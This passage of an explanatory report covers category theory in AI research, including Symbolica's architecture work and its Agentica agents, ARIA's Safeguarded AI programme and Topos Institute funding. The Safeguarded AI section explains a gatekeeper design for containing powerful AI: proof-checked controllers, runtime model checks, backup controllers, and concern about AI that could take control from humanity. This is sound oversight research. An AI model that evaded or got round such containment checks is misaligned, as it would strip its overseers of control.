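The symmetry here is swapping the two pixels. A layer respects it if swapping the pixels first gives the same result as swapping the outputs afterwards. In general, a layer f that respects a symmetry g satisfies

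f(g ▸ x) = g ▸ f(x)

where g ▸ x means "apply g to x". Researchers call such a layer equivariant. For the two pixels, the condition compares these results:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, then apply the layer | ax₂ + bx₁ | cx₂ + dx₁ |
| Apply the layer, then swap | cx₁ + dx₂ | ax₁ + bx₂ |

The rows agree for every image only if a = d and b = c, so the layer has two independent weights instead of four. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the image (3, 5) gives (11, 13), and the swapped image (5, 3) gives (13, 11). Applying the same argument to shifts of a longer row of pixels leads to a convolution, the basic operation of many image-recognition networks. The designer starts with a condition and derives which weights must be equal.

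This method works only for symmetries, and many useful operations are not symmetries. For instance, finding the shortest path through a network is not a symmetry, because nobody can recover information about the other paths from the answer.

### From symmetries to lists

To go further, Gavranović and colleagues describe symmetries as a special case of a more general structure, an algebra. An algebra for a functor F is a set X with a map α: F(X) → X that carries out some operation on X. If (Y, β) is another algebra, a homomorphism between them is a map f: X → Y that satisfies

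f∘α = β∘F(f)

This means that performing the operation and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then performing the operation. For symmetries, F(X) contains every pair of a symmetry and a piece of data, and α applies the one to the other. The equation above then becomes the condition for an equivariant layer. (Symmetries also need a monad, a functor with extra structure, to ensure that two successive symmetries combine correctly.)

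With a different F, the same equation describes functions on lists. Let A be the set of possible items and

F(X) = 1 + A × X

The 1 stands for the empty list, the plus sign means "or", and A × X contains pairs of an item and a member of X. An algebra for this functor consists of a starting value r₀ and a rule r₁ that combines an item with an existing value. Lists themselves form an algebra, whose operations are making an empty list and attaching an item to the front of a list. A homomorphism f from lists to another algebra must satisfy two equations:

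- f(empty list) = r₀
- f(h, then t) = r₁(h, f(t))

Here h is the first item and t is the rest of the list. Programmers call f a fold. Attaching an item affects the result as predictably as a symmetry would, though it isn't a symmetry because it makes the list longer.

If r₀ = 0 and r₁ adds its two inputs, the fold calculates a sum. For the list 4, 2, 6 it works from the end:

| Part of the list | Calculation | Value |
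|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | 0 |
| 6 | 6 + 0 | 6 |
| 2, 6 | 2 + 6 | 8 |
| 4, 2, 6 | 4 + 8 | 12 |

Once someone has chosen r₀ and r₁, exactly one function satisfies both equations, and it works for lists of every length.

A recurrent neural network has the same form, but training determines the rule. The rule is called a cell, and the value it passes along is the hidden state. A very simple cell might be

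r₁(h, s) = wh + us

where s is the hidden state and w and u are weights. Practical cells work with many numbers at once and include nonlinear steps. To allow for these, Gavranović and colleagues move from ordinary functions to Para, the construction that gives each map its own parameter. The cell then becomes a map P × A × S → S, where P contains the weights and S the possible hidden states.

Composed maps in Para normally keep separate parameters, so processing three items would require three sets of weights, whereas a recurrent network uses one set throughout. The paper reuses a single set by copying the weights, as the Strathclyde group had done for the two appearances of the discriminator in a GAN. It also proves that in a general class of these structures, the parameters must come with operations for copying and discarding them. Weight sharing therefore follows from the algebra, so a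 designer doesn't have to add it as a separate rule.

Other functors give other networks:

| Structure | F(X) | Corresponding network |
|---|---|---|
| List | 1 + A × X | A recurrent network that reads a sequence |
| Binary tree | A + X² | A recursive network that combines two branches at a time |
| Stream (an endless sequence) | O × X | A recurrent network that generates a sequence |
| Mealy machine | I → O × X | A recurrent network that takes an input and gives an output at each step |

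O and I are the sets of possible outputs and inputs. For streams and Mealy machines, the arrows run the other way, from X to F(X), because these systems keep producing outputs instead of reducing data to one result. A Mealy machine is a standard model of a device whose output depends on its current state and input. The paper describes recurrent networks as trainable Mealy machines, a description it says is rarely found in the literature. It credits a 2015 essay by Olah with first suggesting the link between network designs and folds.

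### What the theory leaves to experiment

The paper shows that one set of definitions covers several existing designs, including those that geometric deep learning already explained. It contains no experiments or newly trained networks. The general correspondence between a single cell and the complete network built from it is a conjecture, although the paper works out the main examples in full.

Gavranović and colleagues hoped that their theory would lead to networks that can learn only well-typed functions, or even only correct logical arguments and code. They also expected it to explain the choice of nonlinear steps, which geometric deep learning mostly leaves aside. They called it the right path to "not merely explainable, but verifiable AI". This was still a research programme in 2024.

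The practical argument for it was that networks need the right structure to learn algorithms reliably. A fold, for example, applies the same rule to a list of any length. In a 2024 discussion on the category theorists' online forum, Gavranović argued that transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, can imitate a recursive procedure for perhaps 20 steps but eventually fail.

But a network with the right structure can still give wrong answers. Suppose the simple cell needs w = u = 1 to add up a list, but training produces w = 1 and u = 0.99. For a list of three ones, the network gives 2.97, close to the correct 3. For a list of 100 ones, it gives about 63 instead of 100. The network still satisfies both equations for a fold, but it has learned the wrong rule. To verify that it adds correctly, someone would also have to check the weights. It would take experiments to show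 whether networks with built-in structure learn better rules in practice, and the paper reports none.

Morgan promised more than the paper could support. He told Goldman that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer" and was "exceedingly confident" of success, but that promise depended on results that nobody had published. He described the work slightly differently to VentureBeat, saying that the company was mainly building "a description of how to generate architectures", which is a fair summary of the paper's aim.

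### Hype, and what might happen if it worked

Khosla admitted he didn't understand the paper, but told Goldman that "when these really smart people gravitate to an idea, it's an important idea". The remark dismayed some category theorists. On the forum, Morgan Rogers wrote that he didn't want category theory "to be beached by a tech hype tide", though he thought success might at least bring public money for a while. Another member, Noah Chrein, expected more venture capital to follow and feared companies would poach researchers.

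Gavranović agreed that the concern was justified and that it was easy to overpromise. He said he and his colleagues were trying hard to keep the company grounded, and that the team understood the mathematics even if Khosla didn't. When someone asked, half-jokingly, how much of the money would go to other category theorists, he pointed to the job advertisements. The funding would pay for research, staff and computing, and the company was opening offices in Britain and Australia.

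A commenter under Baez's post mocked Morgan's complaint that existing methods couldn't "scale to infinity", saying that nothing in the real world does. Gavranović replied that the press quotation had lost a lot of nuance. The serious question about scaling is how many examples an architecture needs to learn a task. He cited research suggesting that transformers learn some symmetries well but fail at structured recursion. This research was evidence of a problem with transformers in 2024, but it didn't show that Symbolica had solved it.

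John Baez wrote that some category theorists feared hype, but that he was "more worried about what happens if this technology actually works!" He didn't elaborate there. Ten months later, in *Category Theorists in AI*, he wrote that he avoided working on AI partly because people mainly used it to make the rich and powerful more so. *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, a 2024 question on an AI safety forum, raised the possibility that the company would make AI more capable without making it correspondingly easier to verify.

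Gavranović and Lessard wrote in a comment that the research would push models to find patterns that were more robust and also "interpretable and verifiable". If so, the same mathematics would make AI both more powerful and easier to check. This doesn't address Baez's worry about who would benefit, since a company can use a well-understood model for its own ends as easily as an obscure one.

In June 2025, a reader asked under the same post which concrete machine-learning problems category theory was solving. Baez replied that he thought it was better at solving abstract ones.

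### The researchers leave

At Gavranović and Lessard's suggestion, Morgan hired more category theorists, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani. According to Baez, Morgan never fully accepted the new direction and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs, which his research leads had called unviable. After continued disagreements, he fired some of the category theorists and had one removed from his office, and another resigned.

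Baez doesn't name the people who left or give Morgan's side, and he writes that nondisclosure agreements keep those who left from discussing what happened. His account is therefore hard to check, though many of the people in his post are his friends. He concluded that a person who raises a fortune on someone else's idea may then have the power to dismiss the person who had the idea.

Lessard stayed until October 2025 and later became a research fellow at Monash University in Australia. Gavranović moved to Glaive in Glasgow. John Wilmes, who had led the 2024 research programme with them, went to GitHub. Nothing public suggests that these three left because of the dispute Baez describes.

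Gavranović and Lessard stayed interested in category theory after their jobs at Symbolica ended, so the main advocates of the idea that helped the company raise money are now outside it. In December 2025, the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* featured them with two of their DeepMind co-authors, Andrew Dudzik and Petar Veličković. The episode description presents category theory as a possible "Periodic Table" for neural networks.

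### Agentica

Symbolica released the Agentica software development kit on 9 December 2025. Programmers use it to give a language model access to data and functions in a running program. The model writes code, runs it and keeps the results in memory for later steps. It can also start other agents and pass them the objects they need.

Symbolica's *Beyond Code Mode* gives the example of an agent that answers "How much have I spent this month?" The programmer supplies a connection to the data and specifies that the answer must be a number. Agentica works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The code is open source, and Symbolica charges 5% on top of the cost of running the model on its platform.

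A version for people who don't program followed on 19 March 2026. Users describe a task in ordinary English and connect their accounts. Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* (2026) gives examples including tracking flats for rent in San Francisco, managing a team's travel and finding designer sample sales in London.

Symbolica tested the software on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees several pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. An Agentica agent writes a program for the rule, runs it on the examples and corrects it when the results don't match. It may start up to nine sub-agents to explore other ideas. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), published on 10 February, reports these results on the 120 public puzzles:

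| Model | Score alone | Cost per puzzle | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | $3.81 | 85.28% | $6.94 |
| GPT 5.2 | 53.33% | – | 70.27% | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | $1.37 | 49.58% | $10.40 |

Symbolica's own chart uses a score of 59.81% for GPT 5.2 alone, at $2.05 a puzzle, but that covers only 107 of the puzzles. The costs for the two Claude models with Agentica are estimates that assume a discount for reusing earlier text.

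Agentica improved every model's score, but the best model gained the least, about 6 percentage points at 82% higher cost. Much of the benefit may come from just letting a model write and run code. Symbolica mentions another team's Python-based system that couldn't start sub-agents but still scored 68.33% with GPT 5.2, only about two puzzles fewer than Agentica solved.

The improvement looked far larger on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games whose rules the player has to discover. On 25 March 2026, the day the benchmark was released, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 36.08% with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent passed 113 of 182 levels and finished 7 of 25 games, for $1,005. Opus 4.6 alone had scored about 0.25%, for $8,900.

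Symbolica described its score as unverified. In the Hacker News thread *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv pointed out that the official leaderboard doesn't accept systems with a harness, the software wrapped around a model. Another commenter called that restriction arbitrary, since a model can't use any tools without a harness.

The comparison also became outdated quickly. Later in 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that once the newest models understood a game, they generally needed about as many moves as people do. A harness that greatly helped a model in March may help its successors much less, as the results on ARC-AGI-2 had already suggested.

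### How much category theory is left

In August 2026, Symbolica's home page still described the company as "pioneering the application of category theory and type theory". The company's *Intelligence, Redefined* refers to "our category-theoretic architectures" as if they existed, and promises provable facts about its models' behavior "under all conditions". It also says that combining symbolic and neural reasoning in one architecture still requires several fundamental breakthroughs, and it doesn't name a model that uses such an architecture or give test results for one.

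The page connects Agentica to category theory in one sentence, which mentions "types and composition". Symbolica's *Agentica Python SDK* describes software that enforces types while a program runs, so an agent that should return a number can't pass a paragraph to the next step. The connection has some basis, because composing maps also requires the output of one to match the input of the next. But programmers have long checked types without using category theory, and explaining how Agentica works requires none of the algebra in the position paper.

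All five posts on Symbolica's blog between December 2025 and March 2026 were about Agentica, as were the four software projects featured on its GitHub page. The launch posts for the two versions of Agentica don't mention category theory. The company may be continuing its research on architectures in private, but its public results come from finding better ways to use large language models, the technology Morgan had set out to replace.

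## What did the UK's Safeguarded AI programme ask category theorists to build?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds work it considers unlikely to happen otherwise. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", conceived the programme. He asked category theorists for a language in which people and AI systems could write mathematical models of very different things, combine the models and check proofs about the result.

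Symbolica had set out to design new neural networks, whereas Dalrymple assumed powerful AI would exist and wanted a way to check what it produces. In February 2025 Baez called Dalrymple's programme "the most important program linking AI and category theory today".

### The safety argument

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) begins with the limits of testing. In an evaluation, a developer puts a finite list of questions to an AI model and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. An unsafe answer proves there is a problem, but a clean result is little evidence of how the model would answer prompts nobody tried. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers, but they can't try everything either. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that would cover an infinite family of plausible situations.

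He proposed a "gatekeeper", which works in four steps:

1. Human experts, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI system will act. This is the world model.
2. They write a specification, which states in the model's terms what outcomes are acceptable. It might set an upper limit on the probability that someone is harmed who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing.
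3. An AI system proposes a plan or a controller, and searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A simple program checks the proof. The operators use the controller only if the proof passes.

The checker has to be simple enough for people to verify by hand. They then don't need to trust the AI that found the proof, because a false proof would fail the check. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025) quotes an interview in which Dalrymple says he is aiming at AI that is too dangerous to release but not so clever that it can't be contained. Baez compares this AI to a genie, and Dalrymple's work to designing the box that holds it.

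For example, suppose a hospital has only five boxes of a drug and wants an AI system to manage its orders until it has ten.

- **World model:** each day the stock rises by one box or falls by one. Under the proposed ordering policy, the chance of a rise is at least 75%, though nobody knows the exact figure.
- **Specification:** the chance of running out before the stock reaches ten boxes must be at most 1%.
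- **Proposal:** the AI supplies the ordering policy and a formula that gives each stock level n a risk score, V(n) = (1/3)ⁿ.
- **Check:** the score must equal 1 when the stock is zero, and on any day before the task ends, the average score for the next day must be no higher than today's.

If the chance of a rise is exactly 75%, the average score for the next day is

0.75 × V(n)/3 + 0.25 × 3V(n) = V(n)

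and a higher chance of a rise makes it lower. The score therefore never increases on average. Since it reaches 1 if the drug runs out, the chance of running out can't be greater than the score at the start. With five boxes that score is 1/243, or about 0.4%, so the checker accepts the policy. With four boxes it would be 1/81, or about 1.2%, and the checker would reject it.

Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and it is one of the kinds of proof certificate Dalrymple wanted the programme's language to support. Because exact bounds may be too hard to find for large systems, he also allowed some methods whose estimates are only guaranteed to become accurate as computation increases.

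Dalrymple also needed a reason for competing companies and countries to accept these restrictions. In his simplified model, cooperation is rational for them only if the safer route is fast and profitable enough. He aimed for a route that would take under 15 years of research and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He put the prevailing view at about 30 years and 3%, and hoped a successful programme would change it to 13 years and 6%.

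### Why the models need a common language

The hospital's model leaves out nearly everything that affects the stock. A factory makes the drug in a chemical process, which an engineer would describe with differential equations. Lorries deliver it in batches, which a Petri net models well. An epidemic raises demand at random, and other hospitals may start hoarding, which game theorists study. Specialists use different mathematics for each of these parts, and a guarantee about the hospital may depend on all of these parts.

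Dalrymple gives similar examples: a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. He didn't think anyone could list in advance every kind of thing such models would need, so he asked for a "meta-ontology", a general framework in which people can define the kinds of things a problem requires. Differential equations are one such framework, and he wanted a broader one that would contain many existing frameworks.

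ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for theory proposals from April of that year, turned this into a long list of requirements:

| Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Kinds of model | Petri nets, differential equations, Markov decision processes, open games, Bayesian networks |
| Kinds of uncertainty | Known probabilities, several possibilities with no known probabilities, undefined results |
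| Ways to join models | Switching between modes, running side by side with a shared boundary, feeding the output of one into another |
| Ways to compare models | Exact simulation, a simpler model that leaves out no possible behaviour, an approximation with a known error |
| Proofs | Several kinds of certificate, with room for more |
| Revisions | A small change to one part requires only small changes to the whole model and its proofs |

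Jules Hedges's open games are on the list, and the approaches ARIA said it would welcome included categorical systems theory and string diagrams, which show composed maps as boxes and wires. Category theory suits the task because it doesn't fix what the parts of a system are. With a suitable functor, researchers wouldn't have to prove everything again each time someone adds a model. Baez also guesses at a practical reason, that software based on general mathematics is more flexible yet easier to verify.

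ARIA started with the theory because most of Dalrymple's thesis depended on progress in it. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, expected to make 10 to 16 awards, and planned a further £1.9 million for a second year from September 2025. The researchers would explore separate problems at first, then agree on one solution and write a dissertation-length reference. ARIA hoped this could become as important as Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of most databases.

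Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a budget of £14.2 million for three to six teams to turn the theory into software and build its user interface, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue.

### Who received the theory grants

ARIA eventually funded 22 theory projects, all listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. By their titles and published descriptions, 11 of them use category theory as a main tool:

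| Leader | Organisation | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | A theory of how systems join together | Active |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent | Logics for reasoning about systems, based on the same theory | Active |
| David Corfield | Independent | Philosophical ideas such as causality | Active |
| Sam Staton | University of Oxford | Categorical probability | Active |
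| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | Petri nets that switch between modes | Active |
| Paweł Sobociński | Tallinn University of Technology | String diagrams for probabilistic logic | Active |
| Filippo Bonchi | University of Pisa | Measuring how much the behaviour of systems differs | Active |
| Nicola Gambino | University of Manchester | Profunctors (generalised functors) as a common foundation | Active |
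| Fabio Zanasi | University College London | String diagrams for probabilistic processes | Closed |
| Ohad Kammar | University of Edinburgh | A core language for random processes | Closed |
| Jade Master and Zanzi Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | A type theory for categorical programming | Closed |

Of the other 11, four are about verifying neural networks or systems that involve chance, and five are about logic, programs and concurrent processes. The last two are about theories of learning and of complex systems. Some of these researchers also know category theory well, so half is a cautious estimate. *ACT for modeling*, for instance, describes Dominic Orchard, who has a grant at the University of Kent, as knowledgeable about category theory's applications.

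ARIA's list doesn't give grant amounts, but the University of Oxford reports £682,000 for Staton's project, more than twice the total of its other two theory awards. Staton's team is studying imprecise probability, which gives a range for a probability instead of a single number, like the "at least 75%" in the hospital's model. The team includes Elena Di Lavore and Mario Román, who took part in the dispute over the 2026 ACT conference.

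### What Topos and Tallinn are building

Sophie Libkind, Owen Lynch and Myers wrote the Topos proposal while they worked in Berkeley, then moved to Britain to carry it out. They wanted experts, other affected people and computer assistants to design a model of an AI system's surroundings, and they wanted outsiders to be able to audit that model. They also planned to study when a simple model can safely replace a detailed one, including for systems that change both continuously and in sudden jumps.

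Capucci's project builds directly on their framework, and Corfield (2025), in *Category-theoretic systems theory*, put it "at the centre of our approach". The framework's main published account, *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, works out two cases in detail, open Petri nets and deterministic machines connected by lenses. These are only a small part of ARIA's list. A separate paper, *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025), addresses uncertainty and cites Dalrymple's thesis. Capucci and Myers's work on Lyapunov functions, released as a paper in April 2026, is the kind of result the programme needs to make proofs reusable.

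*ACT for modeling* also reports that Topos is putting ideas from the theory into CatColab. Topos demonstrated CatColab in Bristol in August 2025, at a meeting of about 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme. CatColab doesn't have its own entry among the theory grants.

In Tallinn, Hadzihasanovic is extending Petri nets to systems whose rules change. In the hospital example, a national emergency might close one delivery route and open another, so the model would need a different set of possible events from then on.

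### The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification

ARIA has also supported the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (Glaive), the nonprofit company whose staff have included Hedges, Neil Ghani and Bruno Gavranović, all formerly of the Strathclyde group.

Master and Mihejevs led its theory project, with Dylan Braithwaite and André Videla. They planned a type theory for expressing functors and other categorical constructions that existing programming languages don't support. Mathematicians could then write these constructions as code without weakening them, and the team would use the system to develop theorems for Safeguarded AI. ARIA now marks the grant as closed and gives no reason.

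Strathclyde still has a share in an active grant, for Bob Atkey's work with Ekaterina Komendantskaya on a logic for verified machine learning. Capucci, in an August 2025 reply to Baez, described the whole programme as "next-gen control theory" and gave balancing an electricity grid as an example. He wrote that much of the category theorists' work is combining existing methods, and that the novelty is mostly in doing so all at once.

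### The £18 million organisation that ARIA cancelled

The original plan also included a new machine-learning research effort. Its staff would have trained AI systems to write world models in the theorists' language, search for proofs and produce controllers that could pass the checks. ARIA (2025) offered one organisation a grant of £18 million, with applications due by 1 October. The winner would have needed strong security and a governing structure tied to the programme's mission. ARIA had named the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as Scientific Director, to support the effort alongside Dalrymple.

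ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the deadline, having already funded a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that most of the skills the new organisation was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary commercial models, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

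The £18 million went to the languages and software instead. By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had stayed on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis published that month, she writes that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. She puts more weight on making society resilient to AI than on persuading competitors to restrict it, so Dalrymple's argument about cooperation has a much smaller role in her thesis.

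### From supply chains to cybersecurity

ARIA also changed the applications part of the programme. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on guarantees for particular uses of AI. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it.

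ARIA let these projects finish but dropped the next round of funding for systems like theirs, which combine software with physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way to use powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This aim assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA concluded had proved false. ARIA then shifted the main focus to cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need.

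Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security. Power grids and water systems now send signals over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires, and AI is making these systems easier to attack. A first call for cybersecurity proposals closed on 1 July 2026. According to a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has since opened a rolling call for teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will try to break what they build.

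### What the pivot meant for the theorists

On 20 November 2025, about 60 people from the programme were meeting in Edinburgh. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog, reports that all but a few of the theory teams had recently been "cut off from the main project" and could now work on whatever they liked. Myers was originally supposed to combine all their formalisms, which Baez thought would have been a huge job. Three pieces of work remained at the centre:

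- a "categorical core", software for programming with categorical concepts, which Baez thought Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build
- the double operadic theory of systems
- example applications, including one on Petri nets by Master

When Ammann later took over, ARIA announced that there were no changes to the contracts, funding or objectives of the teams working on the tools. Baez wasn't part of the programme and apologised in advance for any errors, but his account and ARIA's can both be true, since a team can keep its grant and still lose its place in the main project. ARIA's list is consistent with this, as 15 of the 22 theory grants are still active, including 8 of the 11 that use category theory. The pivot probably didn't end the other seven, because ARIA had marked them as closed before it published the November interview, and the first phase of theory funding was due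 to end that September anyway.

Fewer category theorists now have a central role, but the programme relies on category theory at least as much as before. Ammann describes the programme as a bet on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations", because Petri nets, electronic circuits and the internal structure of programs can all be treated as diagrams in the categorical sense. Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were due to finish a 300-page account of the whole system by September 2026. ARIA's project page still describes such a reference as an intended output. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

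### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection is that nobody can describe the physical and social world accurately enough for such guarantees to mean much. A proof applies only to the model. Suppose one of the hospital's suppliers closes, and the chance that the stock rises on a given day drops to 60%. The chance of running out is then about 12% instead of 0.4%, even though every step of the proof is still correct.

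The modellers could have allowed for this by assuming only that the chance of a rise is at least 60%. But a risk score that works under this weaker assumption, (2/3)ⁿ, gives a limit of about 13%, and the checker would reject the policy. The assumptions need to be broad enough for the guarantee to be true but narrow enough for it to be useful. This is harder when people are part of the system, because they may hoard the drug once they hear about the shortage.

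Dalrymple anticipated the objection and designed the programme partly to answer it. The language has to handle whole classes of models, so that a guarantee can hold for every model in a class even if nobody knows which one is right. AI would help experts write and revise the models, which would make much more detailed ones practical. He chose early applications on the criteria that scientists should already understand the system, small initial errors shouldn't swamp the predictions, and the difficulty should come mainly from the number of interacting parts.

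His last safeguard is to keep checking the model while the system runs. If new data don't fit, a backup controller can take over. This helps when there is time to react. In the hospital, if the chance of a rise were 75%, four falls in a row would happen only once in 256 times. Seeing them would be strong evidence against that figure, but by then only one box would be left.

These answers are fairly convincing for an electricity grid, whose engineers already rely on mathematical models. They are much weaker for ARIA's most ambitious goal in 2024, a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A network of AI systems would use it to judge whether other AI systems were acting safely. Such a model would have to cover politics and persuasion, which fail Dalrymple's own tests for a good early application. ARIA replied that AI capable of taking control from humanity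 might also be able to help prevent this, if people and AI could state the problem precisely. People would still have to judge whether an enormous model, written largely by AI, was right.

Cybersecurity avoids much of this difficulty, because a program is already a formal object and a model of it can be very accurate. Verified software has also withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter, in a project for the American defence research agency DARPA. But a proof of security covers only the attacks that people thought to include, and ARIA requires applicants to state their assumptions about attackers clearly.

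Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to place more trust in the specifications and assumptions, and she wants better tools for auditing them. She still hopes to extend the methods to subjects such as climate and epidemics. She writes that where the causes are uncertain, researchers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

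## Who pays for this research, and on what terms?

Governments fund most of the Topos Institute's work, and its published accounts give the clearest view of the field's finances. Donors concerned with AI safety give Topos smaller sums with fewer conditions. Symbolica has relied on venture capital, and the CyberCat Institute began with money from 20squares, the company its founders had already set up.

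### The Topos accounts

The Topos Institute had an income of $2.72 million in the year to September 2025, 48% more than the year before. The table gives its accounts in thousands of dollars. The figures for the two earlier years come from the institute's *Financial Statements* for 2024.

| Year to September | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grants and contracts | 871 | 980 | 1,765 |
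| Private grants and contributions | 1,077 | 795 | 916 |
| Other income | 26 | 55 | 37 |
| Total income | 1,974 | 1,831 | 2,718 |
| Expenses | 1,701 | 1,902 | 2,456 |
| Surplus or deficit | +273 | −71 | +262 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 1,026 | 955 | 1,216 |
| Share of income from US federal agencies | 44% | 53% | 34% |

Federal funding fell only slightly, from about $970,000 to about $920,000, but its share of total income dropped from 53% to 34%, mainly because income from elsewhere grew. Topos Research UK, the Oxford subsidiary, brought in about a quarter of the total, including $582,000 in government grants.

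That leaves about $260,000 of government money that went to the American parent but didn't come from US federal agencies. Some of it was probably British. At the end of the year, UK agencies owed the parent and its subsidiary about $192,000, nearly twice what all funders together owed the subsidiary, so they must have owed some of it to the parent. The accounts don't name any agency, so they don't show how much came from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

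### Reimbursement, conditions and reserves

Under a cost-reimbursement grant, Topos spends its own money first and then claims it back. It counts the grant as income only as it spends. On some research grants it can also claim a percentage for indirect costs, such as rent and accounting. The percentage is provisional, and US agencies can audit the claims.

For example, if Topos pays a researcher $10,000 and the provisional rate is 30%, it can claim $13,000. If the agency later sets the final rate at 25%, the correct total is $12,500, and Topos has to give up $500.

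Such a grant covers costs but leaves little to save. The recipient also has to wait for the money. In September 2025, funders owed Topos $385,000, almost two months of its expenses.

Topos counts a conditional grant as income only once it has met the grant's conditions, which may include doing certain work, spending on approved items or raising matching funds. In September 2025 it had $2.36 million in conditional grants and contracts that it expected to receive over the next two years but hadn't yet counted as income. If all of it arrives, Topos will receive about $1.2 million a year, roughly half of what it now spends.

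This figure can change quickly. It was $2.69 million in September 2023, according to the Topos Institute's *Financial Statements* for that year, and $715,000 a year later. Topos earned $980,000 from governments in between, which explains at most half of the fall. The accounts contain no explanation for the rest, but a funder might have cancelled or reduced a grant.

Topos had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $1.22 million, enough to cover about six months of spending at the 2025 rate. Donors had restricted $188,000 of this to particular programmes, and the rest would last about five months. The same calculation for 2023 gives more than six months, so spending has grown faster than net assets.

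The 2025 surplus is also a weaker sign of financial security than it appears, because the American parent's unrestricted funds shrank by about $20,000. Restricted funds grew by $157,000, and the British subsidiary had a surplus of $124,000.

### The dispute over military money

The Topos Institute's *Supporters* page lists ten organisations whose grants have paid for its programmes, without giving amounts. Three are US federal agencies: the National Science Foundation and two Department of Defense agencies, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Topos's accounts don't divide federal income by agency, so they don't show how much of it is military.

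Category theorists argued about such funding in December 2020. Jade Master, then at the University of California, Riverside, and later a leader of Glaive's project for ARIA, had written an article asking mathematicians to stop letting the military benefit from their work. Leinster (2020), in *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”*, brought it to a wider audience and summarised its four main points:

- The department wants access to the mathematical community as well as its results.
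- Mathematics is not too abstract to be useful to the military.
- The department wants to become a normal presence in mathematicians' other communities.
- It will lie to them.

Leinster thought the problem was especially serious in applied category theory in the United States. He wrote that he was interested in the predictable consequences of people's actions, not their moral purity. In his view, mathematicians avoid the subject because those consequences are slow and indirect, and nobody can trace a particular death to a particular theorem. He added that he wouldn't abolish the US military overnight even if he could, because that would cause conflicts and misery.

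Others defended the funding. Mike Shulman, who had been on a research team funded by AFOSR, believed that the US military does more good than harm, and that it has to improve its technology because its adversaries are improving theirs. Ryan Wisnesky pointed out that plenty of mathematicians consider such work ethical and even patriotic. A pseudonymous commenter asked how anyone could refuse money from the Department of Defense but accept it from the rest of the government. Another doubted that turning down DARPA grants would achieve much, and thought researchers should try to change the system instead.

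The commenters also traced the connection back to at least 1963, when Saunders Mac Lane, one of the two founders of category theory, thanked AFOSR in a book. He did so again in the 1971 edition of his best-known textbook. In 2014 AFOSR gave Shulman's team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, $7.5 million over five years to study homotopy type theory, which links type theory to the mathematics of shapes. David Spivak, who later worked at Topos, was an external collaborator.

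John Baez described his own experience of military funding. He worked on a DARPA project about designing complex systems, through a subcontract from Metron Scientific Solutions. The money supported him and two of his doctoral students, including Joe Moeller, and led to new mathematics. The project first looked at how to rescue sailors who had fallen overboard in a yacht race, but its focus later changed to "combat search and rescue", which made Baez unhappy.

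Moeller left because he wasn't comfortable working for the military, and Baez then left too. Baez shared that discomfort but thought his main reason might have been frustration. DARPA wanted results within months, and sometimes the team had only hours to solve a problem. The project's managers seemed to assume that Spivak's ideas about operads, a mathematical way of building systems from parts, were ready to use. Baez wrote that they weren't ready for such complex uses, and that almost nobody had time to develop them.

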